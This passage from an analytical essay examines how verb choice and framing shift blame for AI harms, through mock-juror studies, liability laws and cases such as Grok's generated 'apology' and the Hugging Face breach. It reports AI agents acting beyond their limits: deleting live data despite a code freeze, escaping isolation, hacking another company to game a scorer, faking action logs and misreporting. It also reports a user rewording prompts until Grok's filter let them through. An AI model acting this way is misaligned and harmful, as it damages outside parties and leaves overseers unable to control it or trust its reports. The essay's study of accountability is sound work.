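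The measures are weak, though. Each rests on two sliders, the planning and self-control sliders agreed only moderately, and two-thirds of participants set both sliders about feelings to zero. Most participants also gave the AI no fault, which leaves little variation to explain. Most importantly, the sliders were about chatbots in general. Joo found a stronger link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it, but asked about the AI in the story. Someone can think of ChatGPT as ordinary software and still blame GenAIZ after reading what it did.

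The result counts mainly against the idea that blame for AI comes from people who tend to humanize machines. Scores on Petersen and Almor's questionnaire about that tendency predicted nothing either. It is still an open question whether a particular sentence makes an AI look like an agent. Wording could also shift blame without making readers think about minds, if they simply blame whatever the sentence presents as the cause. One juror gave GenAIZ 65 percent of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave GenAIZ 35 percent, pointing out that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

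The first of those answers closely follows the story, in which GenAIZ "assumed" the old data was irrelevant and deleted it without asking for approval. Everyone who judged that story read the same wording, which presents the AI as the actor and uses a mental verb. The manuscript story is similar, with an AI that "memorized and regurgitated" the book, while the kidnapping story calls GenAIZ a tool. The AI drew the most blame in the two stories with the most active wording, but they are also the two in which it contributed to the harm. Nguyen and colleagues weren't testing wording and never varied it, so their data can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the AI's contribution.

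Verb choice may affect who pays in two steps. Wording that makes the AI the actor may first lead jurors to blame the AI. If the AI is then removed from the parties who can be held liable, the deployer will often avoid some of that blame, and the victim or user will pay the difference. There is still little evidence for the first step. Blame that comes from a verb might also be redistributed differently from blame that jurors assign after answering a dozen questions about cause and duty. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same accident to two groups in different words and then remove the AI as a liable party.

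### "The AI did it" in court

The best-known example of a company blaming its AI rests partly on a paraphrase of the company's argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Moffatt instructions to book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page of the site, customers could not apply after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

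According to Rivers, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers then wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline's argument is odder than this famous version, since it would seem to cover human staff too. The famous wording is Rivers's interpretation, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California state senators, quotes a BBC article that attributes it to the airline.

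Rivers described the chatbot as an actor, with a speech verb ("The chatbot suggested"), but still held Air Canada fully responsible. Because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", Rivers treated its statements as the airline's own, even though software had composed them, and gave the chatbot no separate share of the blame. The customer got none either, because Rivers found it reasonable to rely on one page of a website without checking it against another.

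Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can no longer argue in defense that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Senate briefing identified no defendant who had won with this defense, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's.

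Under the law's exceptions, a defendant can still bring evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people. If the customers in the invented example sued in California, the developer couldn't argue that the assistant wiped the database on its own. It could argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion, and that the firm was reckless to give the assistant access to live records. In practice, "it acted on its own" and "we couldn't have foreseen it" may be hard to separate. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups that opposed the bill, feared that courts would read the ban too broadly and exclude relevant evidence. Legislators added the exceptions in a late amendment.

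The California law doesn't specify who takes on the AI's share of the blame. A jury applying it would be in roughly the same position as the mock jurors in their second round, when the list included every party except the AI.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets rules for dividing blame, but only for claims of unlawful discrimination where an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as a hiring choice or a loan. It wouldn't apply if an AI system deleted a database. Courts must divide the blame between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, and they can't assign any to the claimant unless existing law already allowed it. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to, and neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination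 to the other. Using an automated system is no excuse under any state or federal law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, would shift an AI's entire share of the blame to the company if courts applied it to AI. Nguyen and colleagues quote the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which the employer takes on the employee's entire share. In a Pennsylvania case they cite, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64 percent total put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. If a court treated GenAIZ as Z Inc.'s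 employee, their shares of 40 and 15 percent would add up to 55 percent, as in the top row of the table above.

Vicarious liability reverses the usual worry about wording. A victim's lawyer would want the jury to see the AI as the actor, because the company would bear any blame placed on the AI. But software, unlike an employee, is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say legal scholars have argued for treating AI like an employee, though they don't cite a court that has done so.

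Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and its manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defect even if nobody proves carelessness. The rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original text.

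Two of the directive's articles affect whether liability can shift from one party to another. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, so a user's carelessness doesn't lower what the manufacturer owes someone else. It can be reduced if the victim was at fault, so some of the loss can still fall on victims.

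Under the directive, an AI company escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defense. The company can't rely on the defect having appeared only after release if a software update within its control caused the defect. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

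For the deleted customer database, the directive would probably do very little. Only natural persons can claim, and lost data counts only if nobody was using it for professional purposes, so the firm would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on ordinary national law. The directive also puts liability on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so a firm that connects somebody else's assistant to its records is normally not liable under it. If the same assistant had wiped a family's photographs from a home computer, the family could claim against the developer but would have to show that the assistant was defective.

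## What words do reporters and companies use when an AI does harm?

Researchers wrote most of the sentences in the experiments above, so how much the results matter depends partly on which sentences reporters and companies actually publish. So far, researchers have counted only some of those published sentences.

In the largest count, a 2025 study, Aune, Baker, Mackiewicz and Smith searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". The most frequent pairings were "needs" with "AI" (661 times) and "knows" with "ChatGPT" (32 times), according to *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (SciTechDaily, 2026), which carries Iowa State University's summary of the work. Aune and Mackiewicz had expected humanizing language to be widespread, according to *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*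 (Draisey, 2026).

Many of the 661 sentences don't treat the AI as a person. "AI needs large amounts of data" is the same kind of sentence as "the car needs gas". In others, such as "AI needs to be trained", the verb expresses an obligation. Aune says that many of these are passive and so shift responsibility back to humans. This overstates the shift a bit, because the passive implies that somebody should do the training but doesn't identify them. A few sentences come closer to treating the AI as a person, such as "AI needs to understand the real world".

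A total of 661 is tiny in 20 billion words, but the counts are hard to interpret without knowing what share of sentences about AI use a mental verb. The search also covered only two names, so it would have missed phrases such as "the chatbot decided" and "Grok apologized".

Researchers who count articles instead of word pairs get much larger figures. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, found some humanizing description of AI in 88 percent of news articles and 74 percent of research abstracts from a leading computational linguistics conference. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5 percent of articles centered on language models present the technology as agentic, but only 8.8 percent do so in explicitly mental terms. These figures are compatible with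 the Iowa State result because a long article needs only one such phrase to count, and each team defined "humanizing" differently.

People seem to humanize AI more on social media than in the news. For *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, de Haan (2025) used software that parses sentences to analyze 3.4 million tweets and 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024. Tweets humanized AI markedly more often. The typical verbs were "know", "say" and "think", and the pronouns were mostly male. Mackiewicz's plausible explanation is that journalists have editors and style guides and most people on social media don't. The Associated Press, for instance, discourages its writers from linking human emotions to AI models.

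None of these counts isolates plain action verbs such as "deleted", and none is limited to reports of harm, where the question of blame comes up. Moreno-Medina and colleagues did that kind of count for police killings. Without an equivalent for AI, nobody knows how often news reports present the AI as the actor, and the best evidence on reports of harm comes from individual cases.

### The Grok "apology"

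The case that critics discuss most began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of other people into sexualized images and post them publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk started posting about the feature.

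On December 31, a user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok generated a first-person letter to the "Community" expressing deep regret for making an image of two young girls, calling it a failure in safeguards, and adding that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* shows that another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one saying that critics could log off if they couldn't handle innovation. Others asked for the apology in the voice of a *Star Wars* character.

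Over the next two days, Grok also generated replies to users complaining about the images, including one that contained the sentence "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". In *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*, Mishra and Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters that Grok "said" this. Reuters emailed xAI and received its automatic reply to press inquiries, "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the post, and received the same reply.

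News outlets disagreed about who was speaking in these posts. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* attributed an admission to the chatbot, while The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed it to the company. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* (2026) referred to "the people behind Grok". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, described Grok as looking for a remedy. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collected several headlines, including Newsweek's.

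| Outlet | Wording | Apparent speaker or actor |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, first version | "Grok says" lapses led to the images | The chatbot |
| Newsweek | "Grok Apologizes" | The chatbot |
| CBS News | Grok "acknowledged" lapses, in an "admission" | The chatbot |
| The Daily Beast | "X Admits" | The company |
| IBTimes UK | "they wrote" | xAI's staff |
| DW | Grok "is searching for solutions" | The chatbot or the company |

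Most of these are speech verbs, and the stronger ones imply a speaker who is committed to the words and can answer for them later. People who apologize accept that they did something wrong. People who admit something concede a fact that counts against them, and readers will normally take that fact as true. People who promise a repair should be able to make it or have it made, and others can reproach them if they don't. Grok's text had no such speaker. The chatbot generated a regretful reply for one user and a defiant one for another, it had no authority to speak for xAI, and no one could hold it to the repair.

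"Say" is a weaker verb, since people write that a sign says "closed" without thinking that the sign has opinions. The Reuters headline was a problem because it cited a chatbot as the source for an explanation of what had gone wrong inside a company. "Grok generates text blaming safeguard lapses" would avoid the verb but still put an unchecked explanation in the headline.

The chatbot's explanation also differed from the company's. By January 6, X had posted a statement through its Safety account. According to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026), X wrote that it removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and repeated Musk's warning that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it. The statement did not mention lapses. Later in January, Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally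 zero" naked underage images that Grok had generated. Readers who took the chatbot's text for xAI's position would have believed that the company accepted fault, when it was blaming its users and disputing that the worst images existed.

Even without "acknowledged", the word "lapse" suggests that the company briefly missed a standard it normally meets. Whether that was true here was the main point in dispute. Musk had marketed Grok as having fewer restrictions than its rivals, and in 2025 xAI had added a "spicy mode" for sexual content. Landymore, in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*, quotes a user known for testing Grok's limits who thought somebody had lowered the guardrails "deliberately", since Grok now accepted requests it used to refuse. That was one outsider's opinion and could be wrong, but "acknowledged lapses in safeguards" implies that the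 lapses were a known fact, which they were not at the time.

### The critics and the reporters

Molloy argues that headlines like these let the chatbot "take the fall" while Musk and xAI's executives escape scrutiny, and suggests leading with the company's refusal to answer. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compares the coverage to quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's corporate response.

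The technology journalist Casey Newton, whom Lorenz quotes, had some sympathy for reporters who asked for comment, got an insult, and had only a Grok reply to print. Critics also tend to leave out that in July 2025, xAI had used the same Grok account on X to publish a long apology that people at the company seem to have written. A reporter who remembered that could reasonably wonder whether the new posts were official too. CTV's question was a good way to find out, and once xAI declined to answer, it was accurate to report that this was unclear.

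The critics got some details wrong. Techdirt lists Reuters among outlets whose headlines described Grok as apologizing, but the Reuters headline uses "says", and the story is about the replies to complaints, not the letter that a user had ordered. Molloy writes that no one at xAI said anything, but according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station, an xAI employee told a user on January 1 that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. An employee's casual reply isn't a corporate statement, but it gives the chatbot's claim about fixes some basis.

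Reuters revised its story later on January 2. The new version, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images of women* (2026), described the chatbot as "appearing to acknowledge" the problem, called its posts "sometimes contradictory", and quoted a defiant one as well. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) dropped the chatbot's account of itself. Its reporters instead reviewed ten minutes of public requests and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Experts also told the reporters that xAI had ignored warnings, including a 2025 letter from child safety and other groups that predicted a flood of such images.

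The rewritten story humanizes Grok almost as much as the original. Grok "floods" the site, "complied" with requests and goes on a "spree". But the story also reports what users asked for, what the software produced and what the company had been told in advance, all of which readers can use to assign blame. As in the German crash study, the added facts may matter more than the verbs. Techdirt noted several days later that most of the other articles were still online with their original headlines.

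There is no direct evidence on whether the "apology" headlines took blame off xAI, because nobody has tested how readers respond to a speech verb with a chatbot as its subject. Srinivasan and Abi's experiment with the algorithm named Charles suggests that a humanlike AI does little to protect a company's reputation. In Wang and McGlone's apology experiment, however, people judged an act less harmful when the speaker openly took responsibility for it. If readers thought Grok's letter came from xAI, the company could have gained some of that benefit without apologizing.

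Officials still focused on the company. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, the British technology secretary told X to act, and India's IT ministry wrote to X that the platform had failed to prevent Grok's misuse. The Indian ministry's wording is a good model because it names the company, states what it should have done, and still implies that users did something wrong. But officials have lawyers and know whom they regulate, so their reaction isn't much of a guide to what ordinary readers concluded.

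### What companies write

Company statements about AI harm usually name a cause. Here are seven of them.

| Statement | Cause named | Presented as the actor | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, May 2025 | An "unauthorized modification" | Nobody | Whoever made the change |
| xAI, July 2025 | An update to a "code path" | The update | Whoever wrote and approved it |
| X, January 2026 | Illegal use of Grok | Users | xAI, Grok |
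| Amazon, February 2026 | "User error" | An unnamed engineer | Amazon's own controls, mostly |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Misuse" of ChatGPT | The user, who was also the victim | OpenAI |
| xAI, July 2026 | Prompts meant to defeat safeguards | The user | xAI, except as enforcer |
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent deleted live data | The agent | Nobody |

In its two 2025 statements, xAI blamed a change to the software. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. The passive verb leaves out who made the change, though "unauthorized" suggests that someone acted without permission. xAI also wrote that the change had got around its review process, and that it would add checks so that employees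 couldn't alter the prompt without review. The culprit was therefore presumably an employee, and the review process had been easy to avoid. xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts.

That promise made the next incident easier to examine. In July 2025 Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update to a code path "upstream" of the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. An update can't be at fault in the path model's sense, because somebody has to write and release it. But xAI also listed the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, so readers could see that a person had chosen those words. The published prompts also showed that xAI had told Grok, days before the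 posts, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed that line once the posts appeared. xAI did not dwell on this in its statement.

In the same week, Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported programmer Simon Willison's finding that Grok checked Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. This behavior was different and had a different cause, but it's a reason not to treat "a code path" as a full explanation of Grok's views.

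These two statements are better than their grammar suggests. They identify a mechanism, which outsiders could partly check, and they include a remedy. But they stop at the software change and don't explain who wanted it.

### Blaming the user

The other cause commonly named is the user. The closest real match to the deleted customer database is a case at Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption to one Amazon cloud service in December had started after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the tool decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. In a rebuttal, Amazon wrote that the interruption was small and resulted from user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not from AI. It called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence and argued that any developer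 tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem.

Amazon's facts don't really contradict the newspaper's. The outage may have required both an engineer with too much access and a tool that used that access to delete something. The phrase "user error, not AI error" presents these two contributing causes as alternatives. The argument that another tool could have done the same is partly fair, but a normal tool deletes an environment because somebody told it to, and if the sources are right, nobody told Kiro to.

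"User" is also a slightly odd word here, because when a software company blames user error, people usually think of a customer. Amazon developed and deployed the tool, ran the systems and employed the user, so blaming the user still places the blame within the company. Amazon also wrote that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. These sensible measures mean that the company could have prevented the outage, which counts toward its blame under the path model.

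OpenAI's use of "misuse" is harder to interpret. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his misuse and unauthorized use of ChatGPT. It also said that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

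The noun "misuse" can be used without identifying anyone, but OpenAI named him. The word implies that the product was sound and the person was at fault. In the mock-juror study, jurors shifted some of the blame they first put on an AI to the victim or the user. Here the victim was also the user, and OpenAI was directly asking a court to blame him.

A filing like this is weaker evidence of what a company believes than a press release would be, because defendants generally list every defense they might want in their answer to a lawsuit and can lose the ones they leave out. The public will still read its wording, though, and the family's lawyer objected that the boy had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had designed it to work. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had written that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company knew of this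 weakness at least by then, and a user who simply keeps talking for months isn't obviously misusing anything.

The most elaborate example is xAI's own lawsuit. In July 2026, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported, xAI sued a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The civil complaint describes Grok in at least three ways:

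- It is a "neutral tool, subject to user control", in a passage that Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes.
- It is something that the man "manipulated", a verb in the passages that Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, reproduce.
- It "refused to follow the prompts", according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), until he had reworded them enough times.

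Describing the chatbot as a tool like a hammer helps one part of xAI's case, and saying that it refused requests and had to be misled helps another. A neutral tool has no share in what its user makes, whereas a refusal shows that the company had installed safeguards and the user had to defeat them. A hammer can't refuse or be misled, but the two descriptions can be reconciled, since an image generator with a filter blocks some requests and not others. Still, "refused" makes the filter sound like an employee holding out against a persistent customer. "The filter blocked the user's first requests and let later ones through" reports the same events and makes a reader question how well the filter worked.

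If the allegations are true, the man is obviously to blame, and no choice of verb would change that. It is less clear whether his guilt reduces xAI's, but the bank-robbery experiments suggest that readers don't think it does. Carro and Lagnado's participants put heavy blame on a developer that had ignored its test results, without blaming the user who ordered the crime any less. xAI had the 2025 warning letter, which is a fairly close parallel to the ignored tests. People whose images Grok altered have also sued xAI, as has the city of Baltimore. Masnick and Bode add that xAI wants the man to cover what it may owe to his victims, so the blame that the complaint places on him has direct financial consequences.

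X's actions in January also weaken the claim that users were in control. According to The New York Times, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on January 8, which cut the number of images significantly, and a week later it announced that it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. If the company could do that in two weeks, it could probably have done it earlier. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok chatbot still generated such images when reporters tested it afterward, even when they told it that the subjects had not consented. xAI answered the reporters' detailed questions with the same three words as before.

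### Companies that took the blame

Some companies accept responsibility plainly. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts and writes software, when the agent deleted his live database despite instructions not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He then described the changes Replit was making, including separating test and live databases.

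Masad's sentence makes the AI the actor, the kind of wording critics worry about, but it doesn't seem to have protected anyone. Rivers did much the same in the Air Canada ruling, making the chatbot the subject while holding the airline responsible. The phrase "should never be possible" puts the responsibility on Replit, because only Replit could have made it impossible. Masad also acknowledged the complaint that the agent had ignored instructions for a "code freeze", and wrote that Replit was working on a mode in which the agent only plans and chats. He didn't blame the user, although a company looking for an excuse could have asked why anyone would give an experimental agent access to live data.

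As with Grok, much of the coverage focused on text that the agent itself had generated, in this case a confession to a catastrophic error of judgment. Reporters who quoted the confession as an admission were relying on the same agent that had produced the false claim that Lemkin couldn't restore the data.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them excessively, and it withdrew the update within days. Its later explanation put people, rather than the AI, in the subject position and described a choice they had made. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched anyway because its other tests looked good, and it wrote that "this was the wrong call". Candor was probably easier because the stakes were lower than in the Raine suit and nobody was suing over the update at the time. Still, readers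 can learn from OpenAI's explanation who knew what and when, and they can learn neither from xAI's "unauthorized modification".

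## When is it accurate to say that a model lied, cheated or went rogue?

To write that an agent deleted some data, a reporter only needs to know that the agent caused the deletion. Writing that it lied about the deletion also requires knowing what the agent had registered and what it was trying to achieve, and after most AI incidents nobody publishes that information. One exception is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's software agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Outside investigators analyzed over a thousand records of what the agents did, including the reasoning text they generated as they worked.

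OpenAI was testing how well its models, including a research prototype, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which can use tools and work for long stretches without a person, and tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report that August, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on tasks like these found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Between July 11 and 13, they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for anything that would help them pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message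 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Who acts in each account

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, a judgment about the company. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributed the breach to a single model, though OpenAI had blamed a combination of models. A week later, Fortune (2026) ran a heading stating that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

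In August, Fortune (2026) called the break-in "the rogue AI incident", and the label was still in use when California sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonk (2026) used it without comment in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, while CalMatters put it in quotation marks in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) of the Associated Press wrote that the AI system had hacked another company "on its own". Axios instead made OpenAI the subject of its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

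| Account | Wording | Actor | Implied about intent | Implied about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Models "circumvented controls" | The models | They were trying to pass a test | OpenAI had controls, and the models got past them |
| METR, August | Agents "coordinated a multi-day hack" | The agents | They knew it was outside their task | OpenAI meant to isolate them and didn't |
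| Axios, August | "OpenAI saw warning signs" | OpenAI | It knew something beforehand | It could have stepped in |
| Boone, November | The AI hacked a company "on its own" | The AI | Unclear | Nobody directed it |
| Bonk, November | "Rogue hacking incident" | The AI, by implication | Defiance | OpenAI lost control |
| California, November | OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" | OpenAI | It knew the danger | It chose to test without enough safeguards |

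In the section headings of OpenAI's report, agents "compromised" and "exploited" systems, while OpenAI "detected" the behavior and "is hardening" its security. Every heading with OpenAI as its main subject describes a protective action. OpenAI discloses more about its own role in the text under the headings. In late June, a monitoring alert led staff to agents that were using an internal system as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system. It blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

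OpenAI also calls the models' actions "unintended", meaning that OpenAI did not intend them. The agents planned them at length, so a reader would be wrong to take the word to mean that the models got into Hugging Face by accident.

METR uses many more mental verbs. It says the agents "realized", "believed" and "hoped", and makes them the subject of most sentences about the attack. This is partly because of the investigation's scope. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents, and had excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the training that produced the behavior. METR discloses these limits and acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

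The two reports differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents looked online for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, since many had concluded that their tasks had no solution. "Cheated" fits either account, but "tried to steal the answers" fits only OpenAI's.

California's complaint makes OpenAI the subject and puts the models in a subordinate clause. In the passage that Boone quotes, Attorney General Rob Bonta writes that OpenAI built models that cheat on tasks and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the models' actions "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial", and a press release alleging that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". *California Sues OpenAI Over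 Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI tested them without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The party most determined to hold OpenAI responsible uses mental verbs about the models as freely as anyone. Those verbs help its case, because the more deceptive a model is, the worse OpenAI looks for testing it with safeguards switched off.

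OpenAI replied that it was working to address "misaligned model activity", and that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The phrase "misaligned model activity" doesn't identify who did what, much as "officer-involved shooting" omits who fired. Calling the problem a "challenge" that labs have "identified" also makes it sound like something they came across, although they built the models that pose it.

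Making the company the actor doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as an internal prototype it never meant to release. The office may have meant "let loose", but most readers will think of a product launch.

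### The argument over "civilizations"

On August 29 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of the incident and then recorded it as a video, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). It described three secret AI civilizations that rose and fell inside OpenAI over three months, and compared two of the agents to Philip and Alexander of Macedon. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading" because of its human language, and within days many others had joined the argument (Hurley, 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*). Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth.

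Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes different kinds of objections. Seth worried that the story could distract from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements, and could also persuade people that AI agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini argued that the model "did not want to escape" and that the real cause was the race between labs, which gives them a strong incentive to neglect security. Patel replied that the agents' behavior can't be understood without concepts like intention and motivation, and noted that the agents called themselves a "collective". Their behavior is better evidence than their name for themselves, which is weak evidence for the same reason that Grok's apology was.

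Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that "rogue" implies "*independently* deciding to do something that was prohibited" and lets companies avoid their responsibility to prevent it. Eryk Salvaggio, Leif Weatherby and a September article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also object that such words excuse companies. Higgins quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". Criticism of that wording is fair, since "shouldn't have" holds the agents to a duty and doesn't mention what OpenAI should have done.

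The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) that human terms predict what agents do better than the alternatives. He says that people who think of agents as ordinary programs need a new theory for each surprise in the incident, such as agents taking risks for the group, giving one another orders or refusing to cooperate, while people who think of them as roughly human-like would expect all of this. Goedecke adds that human terms needn't imply anything about inner experience. People say that Amazon "wants" something without meaning that it has feelings, and "trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "multiplying floating-point numbers".

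Goedecke is right about the chess program. Explaining its behavior in terms of the king lets a viewer guess what it will do if the attack comes from the other side, while explaining it in terms of numbers doesn't. The case for agents is weaker because most of the examples are explanations after the fact. A theory that agents are broadly human-like would have fitted a mutiny or a mass confession equally well. Goedecke claims that people who thought this way predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. That is better support, though a successful prediction picked out afterward doesn't show how many others failed.

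Comparing models to dishonest people also gets some things wrong. METR found that agents worked hard on faking the logs of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record would see both. A student who forges an exam script would normally hide the plan too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. People also behave better when they can see the rules, but seldom by that much.

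*AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026) describes agents as acting out patterns from the human writing they learned from, a view that fits neither camp. If this is right, we would expect agents to talk of sacrifice and loyalty when hundreds of them face a common obstacle, and to stop resembling people in situations the stories don't cover.

### A test for deception

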